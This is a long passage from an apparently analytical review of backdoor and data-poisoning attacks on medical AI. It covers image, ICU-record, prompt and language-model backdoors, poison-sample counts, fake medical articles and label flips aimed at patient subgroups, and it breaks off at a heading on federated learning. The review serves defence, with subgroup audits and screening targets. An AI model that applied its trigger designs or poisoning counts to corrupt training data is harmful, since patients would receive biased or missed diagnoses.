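| Task | Share of training data poisoned | Attacker's aim | Success, frequency trigger | Success, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying 25,331 skin images | 10% | Call every lesion actinic keratosis | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Outlining kidney tumours in 210 CT scans | 30% | Label tumour pixels as kidney | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| Finding artefacts in 2,147 endoscopy frames | 20% | Label artefacts as instruments | 16.6% | 10.5% |

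On skin images, the new trigger was harder to see than the patch but no more effective, and accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% without poisoning. The advantage on kidney scans is less certain than the averages suggest, because the patch's success rate had a standard deviation of 18 points across the test runs. Feng and colleagues also don't report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same errors. Their clean kidney model outlined tumours imperfectly, so it would have labelled some tumour pixels as kidney anyway, and the endoscopy result may be mostly ordinary error.

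At first, blending in other, unrelated photographs also set off the frequency-trigger backdoor in 83% of cases. The researchers added training images that contained these false triggers but had correct labels, and the rate fell to 7%. An attacker who skipped this step might leave a backdoor that goes off by accident and exposes the attack.

### Patterns of missing values

Intensive care records have many gaps because staff in an emergency cannot measure everything every hour. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used those gaps as a trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. Using MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, they attacked models that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

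Before training, a program turns each stay into a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, such as blood pressure. On average, 57% of the cells are empty. The program fills each empty cell with the last known value or a default. It also produces a second grid, the mask, which has a 1 for each cell that staff measured and a 0 for each cell it filled. Developers often also feed the mask to the model, because what staff chose to measure helps predict the outcome.

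The trigger is one particular mask. The attacker edits some training records so that they produce this mask, and reverses the outcome labels on those records. Every number in the edited records can still be plausible. A random mask would look odd next to real ones, so Joe and colleagues trained a neural network on real masks and used it to generate the trigger.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time against a linear model when 0.4% of the training records were poisoned. An earlier attack, which altered the measurements themselves, needed to poison 3%. The researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the models ranked dying patients above survivors. With 2% of the training records poisoned, this score fell by as much as 0.45 on records with the trigger, to below the 0.115 expected from random guessing. On clean records it fell by only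 0.01 on average.

An attacker who wants the model to miss deaths has fewer records to relabel, because only 13.5% of the training records ended in death. Relabelling a large share of them removes the examples from which the model learns to recognise a dying patient. At 5% poisoning, the model also performed worse on clean records, which the people running a project could notice. The claim that a human inspector would overlook the trigger is less well supported than the other results, because it rests on a numerical comparison of masks and no inspector took part.

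Joe and colleagues also made a version of the attack that targets patients weighing over 80 kg. When they poisoned only the records of these heavy patients, the trigger also worked on lighter patients. They therefore added records of lighter patients with the same mask and their true outcomes, which concentrated the damage on the heavy patients. A subgroup audit would probably miss this attack, since heavy patients without the trigger get normal predictions.

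The obvious defence is to train the model without the mask. Joe and colleagues accept that this may weaken their attack, but the model then loses useful information. Some of the pattern may also remain in the filled-in values, because a run of identical readings suggests that nobody took a measurement.

### Poisoned prompts for foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. The four medical foundation models in *BAPLe++* match images with text. To classify an X-ray, such a model compares it with a short description of each possible diagnosis and picks the closest. In prompt learning, a hospital leaves the model unchanged and trains only the prompt, a short series of numerical codes placed before each diagnosis. This takes very little data. Khan and colleagues used 32 images per class.

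In 2024, Hanif and colleagues showed with an attack called BAPLe that a prompt can contain a backdoor. The attacker adjusts the prompt and a faint noise pattern together until the model matches images with the noise to the target diagnosis and clean images to the right one. The model itself does not change, so a hospital can't detect the attack by comparing the model's checksum with the developer's.

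Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on twelve combinations of model and dataset, covering chest X-rays and tissue slides, with 5% of the images poisoned. The success rate was above 95% in ten combinations, and the lowest was 82%. Older triggers were less reliable. The patch from *BadNets* succeeded at least 94% of the time on BioMedCLIP but at most 51% on MedCLIP, and the frequency trigger's success rate ranged from 17% to 73%.

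These figures make the attack look harder to detect than it is. The noise is too faint to see, but the trigger also included a small fixed patch in a corner of the image, which a radiologist might notice. For MedCLIP on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, accuracy on clean images was 47.2% with the poisoned prompt, compared with 58.5% with an unpoisoned one, and Khan and colleagues attribute part of that drop to the attack. A hospital with its own test set should notice a drop that large.

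Prompts are small and easy to share, so a poisoned one could spread between hospitals that use different models. Khan and colleagues tested this by moving prompts and triggers from one model to another without adjusting them. The success rate of backdoors made on MedCLIP fell by less than ten percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but backdoors made on BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP. A project therefore cannot assume that a prompt made for another model is harmless.

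### Triggers that nobody planted

Models trained on untampered data can also learn to depend on marks that have nothing to do with disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and pooling data from several hospitals encourages it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained to identify where an X-ray came from misclassified only 14 of 30,450 test images from the two institutions.

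A model that can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from can score well without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

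The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. A model trained on very unequal pneumonia rates did better on new images from those institutions than one trained on equal rates, but it did not do better on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the model was using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

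Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is also a clue, suggesting that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was visible and 0.770 when it was not. When the team tested MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. They also looked for scanner shortcuts, but images from one manufacturer had an "R" in the corner, so they could not separate the effect of the scanner from that of the letter. The scanner result is also very uncertain because only four of that manufacturer's test images showed a collapsed lung.

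### Why planted and accidental triggers look alike

Training treats an attacker's patch and a hospital's "R" marker the same way, as patterns that predict a label. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. In their example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an image classifier trained on untampered data label the photograph "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

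Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StealthMark* that endoscopy and ultrasound images often contain black borders, coloured patches and text. These are also common choices of trigger, so a planted trigger can be hard to tell from an ordinary feature of the image. They plant a backdoor for a legitimate purpose, as a hidden watermark that lets a model's owner prove that somebody has copied the model. A project that finds a planted trigger therefore still has to find out who put it there and why.

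The strength of a trigger's effect gives some indication of whether it was planted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. Its researchers searched for small patches that would fool traffic-sign models with no backdoor. The patches they found were less reliable than planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time. This difference may not hold in hospitals, where an accidental shortcut can be very strong and a real attacker might settle for a weaker trigger. Reese and colleagues also warn that accidental weaknesses can cause false alarms in backdoor detectors.

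Khaddaj and colleagues propose looking for the strongest feature in the data, whatever its origin. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ measures how well the model fits an example with the feature that it has not trained on, when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. If some natural feature turns out to be stronger than the planted trigger, it would also serve an attacker better, so the defender has no reason to ignore it. This seems right for a hospital deciding whether to use a model, because a marker that changes diagnoses is dangerous whoever introduced it. Intent matters for the next step. An accidental shortcut calls for better balanced data, while a planted one means that somebody with access may try again.

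### Getting the trigger to the deployed model

Delivering the trigger to the model in use is the attacker's second step, and often the harder one:

| Attack | Control needed during training | Control needed at the point of use |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | Some images and usually their labels, or the training itself | Add the patch to the file, or place an object in view of the camera or scanner |
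| Frequency trigger (Feng and colleagues) | Images and labels, 10–30% of them in the experiments | Alter the image file before the model receives it |
| Missing values (Joe and colleagues) | Some records and their outcome labels | Edit up to 48 hours of a patient's record before the model receives it |
| Poisoned prompt (Khan and colleagues) | Training of the prompt, as a service provider or as the publisher of a shared prompt | Add the matching noise and patch to the image file |

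In federated learning, a dishonest site can put the backdoor directly into its update, but it still has to deliver the trigger later.

A distant attacker who slips poisoned images into a public collection has no obvious way to alter a particular patient's X-ray inside a hospital a year later. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack. The detectors often fail on kinds of model they were not built for, so their failure to find an attack is only mildly reassuring.

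Insiders already have much of the access they need. A radiographer places side markers next to patients as part of the job, and an engineer who maintains the link between the image archive and the model can change every file that passes through it. But an insider who can alter live data may not need a backdoor, because someone able to rewrite two days of a patient's record could enter false vital signs instead. The backdoor's advantage is that a doctor looking at the same image or record may see nothing wrong, whereas staff at the bedside might well question a false blood pressure. This advantage is considerable for an image trigger too faint to see, but smaller for the missing-value trigger, because deleting dozens of readings from a critically ill patient's record could also attract attention.

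The second step is easiest for people who legitimately supply the model's input. For instance, if an insurer used a model to approve treatments, a clinic that submitted the images would control every pixel and could have a financial motive. The clinic would still need to influence the training data or work with someone who could.

An attacker can avoid the second step by choosing a trigger that is already in the images, such as the make of scanner that one hospital uses. But clean training images from that scanner have correct labels, which contradict the false association, so the attacker has to poison enough images to outweigh them. The errors also affect every patient scanned on that machine and appear in any test set that includes its images. A project can look for these errors by measuring error rates separately for each scanner type and for images with and without markers or drains.

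This test fails if the trait is missing from the test data. For example, a hospital with scanners that no other member uses might join the consortium after testing. Repeating the test on the new hospital's images, with labels that the consortium trusts, would close that gap. For triggers that someone has to add, the project can limit who may change images and records before they reach the model, and keep the originals so that a reviewer can compare the versions.

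## How many poisoned records are enough

Researchers usually express the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. The same 250 poisoned X-rays are 2.5% of a collection of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a collection of a million. This dilution protects a project only if the attack's success depends on the share. If it depends on the number of poisoned records, a consortium that pools more data is no safer, and it gives more people the chance to add poisoned records.

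### Backdoors in language models

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned records matters comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

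With the standard amount of training text for each model size, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked at every size. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a noticeable breakdown, and 250 documents produced rises of more than 200. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents.

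Bigger models may learn faster from a few examples, which would offset the dilution. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which compared 24 models, reports that larger ones are more susceptible. But Souly and colleagues also kept model size fixed in a test of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the trigger made the model answer harmful requests.

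The number needed differs between tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that whether a backdoor took hold during fine-tuning depended on the number of poisoned examples, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

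### False medical articles in web text

An attacker can also corrupt a medical language model without a trigger, by spreading false claims in the text it learns from. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes how researchers at New York University did this with The Pile, a large public text collection that includes medical papers and pages from the open web. They used GPT-3.5 to write fake medical articles, which cost less than $100 per 50,000, and replaced some of the ordinary training text with them.

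The smallest attack replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful content rose by 4.8% and that the 2,000 articles containing the claims cost $5 to generate. People judged the harm by reading what the models wrote after short prompts about vaccine safety and side effects. The rise was narrowly statistically significant, with a P value of 0.038 in Carew's summary for clinicians, which also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

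TechSpot reports that the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the harm appeared in free text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar gap, with exam scores nearly unchanged after poisoned fine-tuning.

The New York team tried to repair poisoned models by instructing them to follow evidence-based medicine, giving them relevant PubMed abstracts, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The first two methods might work better on a modern assistant, because these models had not learned to follow instructions.

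The researchers had more success with a filter on the model's output:

1. GPT-4 breaks a passage into claims, each consisting of two medical terms and a relation, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
2. A second model finds the closest match in a knowledge graph, here a database of 416,302 such claims drawn from the medical literature.
3. The filter flags a claim as potentially harmful if the matched claim is not in the graph. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the verdict.

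The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall, $R$), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision, $P$). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} = 0.857$$

The filter would probably do worse than this in use. The study's supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of answers were harmful, roughly TechSpot's figure for the smallest attack, about one in nine flagged passages would be harmful. The filter could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it would block too many good answers if it ran unattended. It checks text a model has already written, so it does not clean the training data or protect an image model.

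The team estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the training data matters. Souly and colleagues' result does not refute this, because their attack taught models a rule about a secret trigger, which ordinary documents do not contradict. False claims about vaccines are contradicted by plenty of accurate text in The Pile.

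### The evidence behind 100 to 500 samples

Abtahi and colleagues apply the count to health care in general. Their claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset, rests on a table of earlier work:

| Kind of model | Poisoned samples | Attack success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
| Language models tuned on human feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | Synthetic feedback |
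| Convolutional image networks | 100–500 | 70–95% | General image benchmarks, some medical images |
| Vision transformers | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image benchmarks |
| Federated language models | 250 | At least 60% | Simulated federation with one malicious member |
| Scheduling agents | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

The citations support the table less well than its precise ranges suggest. Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets*, which tested no medical images, for the claim that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to compromise an image network, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. The vision-transformer row cites a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. The first row and the federated row both cite a 2023 study of ordinary instruction tuning by Wan and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, that study did not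 test how the attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. A footnote to the table lists ten more references in a supplement, so the ranges may have some further support.

Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers. The share of images poisoned was a poor measure of whether an attack would succeed. When the researchers poisoned 1% of the images and varied the size of the dataset, success followed no consistent trend. A few hundred poisoned images can also be too few. With 500 among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best of six attacks succeeded 26% of the time and the two backdoor attacks less than 3%. All six kept the original labels and made only faint changes to the training images, which is much harder than adding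 a visible patch and a false label. Ordinary training practices also weakened some attacks. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut one attack's success from 88% to 19%.

Other experiments used far fewer than 100 images. For Tamang's backdoor in shrunken chest X-rays, 1% was enough, or about 47 images. *Checkerboard* (2026), which studied backdoors that leave labels correct, poisoned 20 of 162,770 images in a set of celebrity faces but 520 of 129,395 in a set of larger, more varied photographs. The researchers chose these numbers and did not present them as minimums, but the numbers suggest that the task matters more than the size of the dataset.

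No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept the number of poisoned medical images constant while varying the size of the dataset. A recent biomedical experiment, *Poisoning the Genome*, tested backdoors in models that generate DNA sequences. No trigger worked until poisoned sequences made up about 0.35% of the data used in training up to that point, and the easiest trigger worked every time by 0.69%. *Poisoning the Genome* did not repeat the test with datasets of different sizes, so the threshold could equally well be a number of poisoned sequences rather than a percentage.

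### When the count matters and when the share does

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned images matters because the model trains on each one repeatedly. Over three to five epochs (full passes through the data), 250 poisoned images add up to 750 to 1,250 exposures. They consider this enough regardless of the amount of clean data. But the model also trains on every clean image three to five times, so repetition leaves the proportions unchanged. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned for only a single epoch, so repetition cannot be essential.

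A more convincing explanation is that clean images, which lack the trigger, barely change the model's response to it. With 64 images to a batch, a million images make 15,625 batches, and nearly all of the 250 poisoned images land in separate ones. A dataset of 10,000 makes only 157 batches, of which about 125 contain a poisoned image. An epoch on the larger dataset therefore includes more steps that strengthen the model's response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of such steps, because they needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into each batch.

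The share matters when clean examples contradict the planted lesson. Suppose that $n_p$ poisoned images with some feature have the attacker's label, and $n_c$ clean images with the same feature have a different, correct label. If the model cannot tell the two sets apart in any other way, it has to give them all the same probability $q$ of the attacker's label. The usual loss for these images is

$$L(q) = -n_p \log q - n_c \log(1-q),$$

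which is smallest when

$$q = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}.$$

For a trigger that appears in no clean image, $n_c$ is zero and $q$ is 1, whether the dataset has ten thousand images or a million. If the attacker uses something that clean images share, such as the make of a scanner, 250 poisoned images give a probability of 20% against 1,000 contradicting images and 2.4% against 10,000, so pooling more images from that scanner dilutes the attack. Real networks can use other details to tell images apart, so the formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

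The same reasoning weakens the claim about 250 images in Abtahi and colleagues' pneumonia scenario, where the target is a patient group. If a million X-rays include 5,000 pneumonia cases from that group, 250 false labels affect only 5% of them, and the model also trains on the other 95%, whose correct labels contradict the false ones. It is much more plausible that a few hundred images would be enough if the attacker also adds a trigger. In their fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset with clean examples of harmless requests, which did not contradict the backdoor.

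Adding clean data can also dilute the poison if a team trains for a fixed number of batches instead of a fixed number of epochs, as some do, because the model then sees each poisoned image fewer times. In 100,000 batches of 64, a model trains on each image 640 times if the dataset has 10,000 images, but only about six times if it has a million. Long stretches of clean data between poisoned images may also let a backdoor fade, as the English-to-German one did.

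Mathematical results leave the question open. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) concerns simple models, for which a single poisoned example can be enough. In the earlier results it reviews, the number required ranges from a constant to a fixed share of the dataset. Even a constant can be large. One of these bounds for linear classifiers grows with the number of input values divided by the error rate the attacker will accept. For a 28-by-28 image and a 5% error rate, that is on the order of 16,000 examples, far more than practical attacks have needed.

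### Setting a screening target

A project defending against added triggers should assume that a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned records are enough and that more clean data will not help. It should therefore set its screening target as the number of poisoned records that may remain, not as a share of the dataset. A screen that catches 90% of poisoned images misses 25 if there are 250, but if there are 1,000 it misses 100, which is twice as many as Tamang needed. A high catch rate is of limited use unless the project also caps how many records one person can add before somebody else reviews them.

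A project can estimate its own threshold by planting a harmless trigger in copies of its dataset, for instance in 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 images. It then trains several models at each level and notes where the attack begins to succeed clearly more often than it does on an unpoisoned model. A real attacker may have a better trigger, so the project should prepare for attacks that use far fewer images than that. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model or training procedure.

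Random inspection becomes expensive if the attacker needs only a fixed number of records. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned images, a random sample has to contain about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size:

| Dataset | Images | Share poisoned | Images to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialist collection | 10,000 | 2.5% | 120 |
| RSNA pneumonia images | 26,684 | 0.94% | 320 |
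| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 0.066% | 4,500 |
| Large pooled collection | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 11,900 |

The reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned image, which is unlikely if the trigger is faint.

Checking each institution's records separately makes the poisoned share larger where the poisoning occurred. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 records each, and one of them has 250 poisoned records. These are 0.025% of the whole but about 1.25% of that institution's contribution. Separate checking does not save work in random inspection, because inspectors do not know which institution to sample and have to inspect about 240 records from each. It does help statistical screening, which has a better chance of finding a cluster of odd records among 20,000 than among a million.

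For attacks that target a trait patients or images already have, the limit on poisoned records should be a share of the affected group, not of the whole dataset. If a group has only 60 pneumonia cases, six false labels corrupt a tenth of them, yet all six would fall within a limit of a few dozen poisoned records.

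## Label changes that harm one patient group

An attacker who can change labels can make a model perform poorly on one group of patients without using a trigger. If the model can recognise the group from the image, false "no finding" labels on that group's images train it to give those patients a lower probability of disease.

Suppose that among all children whose X-rays look a certain way, a fraction $p$ really have pneumonia. If the attacker picks a share $r$ of the children's pneumonia labels at random and changes them, the fraction of those X-rays still labelled "pneumonia" is

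$$q = p(1-r),$$

and the model learns $q$ instead of $p$. The hospital calls a patient sick when the model's probability reaches a threshold $t$, so the model now flags a child only if

$$p \ge \frac{t}{1-r}.$$

With a threshold of 30% and half the labels changed, the model flags a child only if the true probability of pneumonia is at least 60%. It misses every pneumonia among children whose true probability is between 30% and 60%, whom a clean model would have flagged. But each child's predicted probability shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of children by risk stays the same. The AUC depends only on that ranking, so it can look normal within the group even as the miss rate rises.

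### Seven poisoning rates in 17 patient groups

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this attack on the RSNA chest X-rays. They split the images five different ways, each time with about 18,500 for training, 2,700 for validation (checking the model during training) and 5,500 for testing. They used DenseNet121, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs. Each experiment targeted one of 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. The researchers changed 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the group's pneumonia labels in the training and validation sets, but did not change the test labels.

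To compare groups, they subtracted the overall miss rate from each group's miss rate at each poisoning rate, then fitted a logistic curve to the differences. They used the slope of that curve, $\nu$, to measure the group's vulnerability. A positive $\nu$ means that the group's miss rate increased relative to the overall miss rate as the poisoning rate rose.

| Targeted group | $\nu$ on RSNA | $\nu$ on CheXpert | $\nu$ on MIMIC-CXR |
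|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Age 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The researchers drew no conclusions about patients over 80, who account for only 50 test images.

Because the measure is relative, some of the results may look more selective than they are. When the researchers attacked female patients, $\nu$ was 3.91 for them and −3.91 for male patients. The overall miss rate is an average over the two sexes, so if the rate for one sex is above it, the rate for the other must be below it, even if nothing has changed for male patients. The ranking of the sexes is also unreliable, because male patients were more vulnerable in two other network designs. The age results were more consistent, with the youngest patients the most vulnerable and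 those aged 40 to 60 the least in all three designs.

Damage often spread to patients who resembled the targeted group. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60. When the researchers changed the labels of girls and young women up to age 20, $\nu$ was 1.99 for males of the same age and −0.18 for the targeted females. The model apparently distinguished children from adults much better than girls from boys. The worst-affected group in an audit may therefore not be the one the attacker targeted.

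When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the poisoned models on 191,023 frontal X-rays from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC-CXR, most of the bias carried over. The bias against the youngest group did not, which they attribute to the absence of children from both collections. The 0–20 age band contains about 1,700 CheXpert images and 1,500 MIMIC-CXR images, but these are presumably of patients aged 18 to 20, and their results resembled those of the 20–40 group. The model seems to have learned the error specifically for children's chests. A hospital that relied on these two collections to check the model would have approved it even though it missed pneumonia in children.

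### Why the overall miss rate barely moves

The overall miss rate is an average of the groups' miss rates, weighted by each group's share of the sick patients. If a group holds a share $s$ of all positives and nothing changes for anyone else, then

$$\text{change in overall miss rate} = s \times \text{change in the group's miss rate}.$$

If a group accounts for 5% of the positive cases and its miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall miss rate rises only from 20% to 21%. In a test set with 1,000 pneumonia patients, the model would miss 210 instead of 200, a difference well within the variation expected by chance. Within the group, it would miss 20 of 50 patients instead of 10.

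| Group's share of all positives | Overall miss rate if the group's rises from 20% to 40% | Overall miss rate if the model misses the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.2% | 20.8% |
| 5% | 21% | 24% |
| 20% | 24% | 36% |
| 40% | 28% | 52% |

An attack is therefore easiest to hide in a small group. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of recognising vehicles by sound, states the corresponding limit for overall accuracy, which cannot fall by more than the targeted class's share of the data. Trucks made up about 3% of its recordings. After the researchers changed 48 truck labels to "car", the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

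### Whether the model can recognise the group

The harm stays within one group only if the model can tell that group apart from the others. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this on 192,090 mammograms, using a model that sorted breast tissue into dense and non-dense. They took one group at a time and relabelled 30% of its patients in category C (the milder of the two dense categories) as non-dense. Three of the groups were defined by scanner make, which a network could identify perfectly from the images. For comparison, they also split the images at random into thirds, which no network could tell apart.

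The table gives the share of dense images that the model found in the group with changed labels:

| Group with changed labels | Share of all images | No labels changed | Training labels changed | Training and validation labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| A random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

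For the two smaller makes of scanner, most of the harm stayed within the group. In the random thirds, changing only the training labels did almost no damage, but when the validation labels were changed too, all three fell to about 83%.

The Hologic result depended heavily on the validation labels. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold so that the model called 10% of the validation images labeled non-dense dense. After the label changes, about a fifth of those images were actually dense. Because the model's correct answers on these dense images counted as false alarms, reaching 10% required raising the threshold until the model missed about half of them. Protecting only the validation labels would have prevented most of this loss, but not the harm to the smaller groups.

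One possible defence is to remove the information that identifies the group. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, using CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. A foundation model had reduced each scan to 1,408 numbers, from which a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers trained another network to change the numbers so that they contained less information about age and sex, and the accuracy for sex fell to 64.7%.

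Zheng and colleagues then flipped between 0 and 100% of the cancer labels for one sex. With the original numbers, the difference between the sexes in the share of cancers found reached nearly 100 percentage points. With the rewritten numbers, it was at most 4.6 points for cancer within a year. This is good evidence that the attack works by recognising the group, but much weaker evidence that the defence protects patients, because for the poisoned models they report only the difference. A model that missed cancers equally often in men and women would also have a difference of zero.

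### What "undetectable" means

*Hidden in Plain Sight* calls these attacks undetectable in its subtitle, meaning that the group's results get worse while the overall results do not. The researchers could still measure the harm because their test set had correct labels and recorded patients' ages and sexes. Any project with such a test set can run the same subgroup audit. The harm would have been harder to detect with the validation set, because its poisoned labels match the poisoned model's predictions.

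Even the claim about overall results is doubtful for large groups. Changing 75% of female patients' pneumonia labels significantly raised their miss rate, yet the researchers found no significant effect on the model as a whole. Dilution cannot explain this, because female patients make up more than 40% of the images, but the threshold might. If the researchers recalculated it for each model, a lower threshold would have caught more pneumonias in men but caused more false alarms. When Stanley and colleagues changed the Hologic training labels and set the threshold on clean ones, false alarms on GE images similarly rose from 17.0% to 22.8%. And with only five training runs per setting, the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

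A subgroup audit can also miss the harm if it only compares groups with each other. In the children's experiment, after the researchers changed half of the 0–20 group's pneumonia labels, the share of pneumonias the model missed was still 4 percentage points lower in that group than overall. When they changed 75% of the labels, the share was 5 points higher than overall, but this difference was not statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attacker could change just enough labels to make the targeted group look exactly average.

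The audit should therefore compare each group's results with a limit set in advance, or with the same group's results under a model trained on trusted labels. It should also measure the miss rate at the threshold the hospital will use. The children's AUC did not change significantly up to a poisoning rate of 75%, as the formula for $q$ would predict, but their miss rate did. These checks don't help if the test set doesn't record the trait the attacker chose, or contains too few sick patients from the group.

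### An attack or an existing disparity

Unpoisoned models also miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others, so a high miss rate in one group is not enough to show that a model was poisoned. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured how often a chest X-ray model classified sick patients as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, cites an evaluation on CheXpert in which performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

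It may not be possible to tell from the labels either whether someone changed them deliberately, because honest mistakes can also concentrate in one group. Stanley and colleagues designed their label changes to imitate such mistakes, which they say could come from a less experienced radiologist at a centre that serves a particular population, a poor scanner in an under-resourced clinic, or software that misreads reports written in another language.

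Honest readers tend to disagree about borderline images, which is why Stanley and colleagues changed only category C. The random relabelling in *Hidden in Plain Sight* would also have changed the labels of obvious pneumonias. A cluster of obvious pneumonias marked "no finding" in one patient group is hard to explain by the difficulty of reading the images. A careful attacker could avoid creating such a cluster by relabelling only doubtful cases.

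The original radiology report is a better clue where it is available. If the report describes pneumonia and the label says "no finding", the error arose after the radiologist read the image, which points to the labelling software or somebody with access to the labels. If the report is also negative but a new reading finds pneumonia, underdiagnosis in the clinic is the more likely cause. If the labels turn out to be right, the group may have too few training examples. In all of these cases, the hospital should not use the model on the affected patients. It needs to know the cause to decide whether to correct the labels, collect more data or investigate a person.

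### One dishonest participant in a federation

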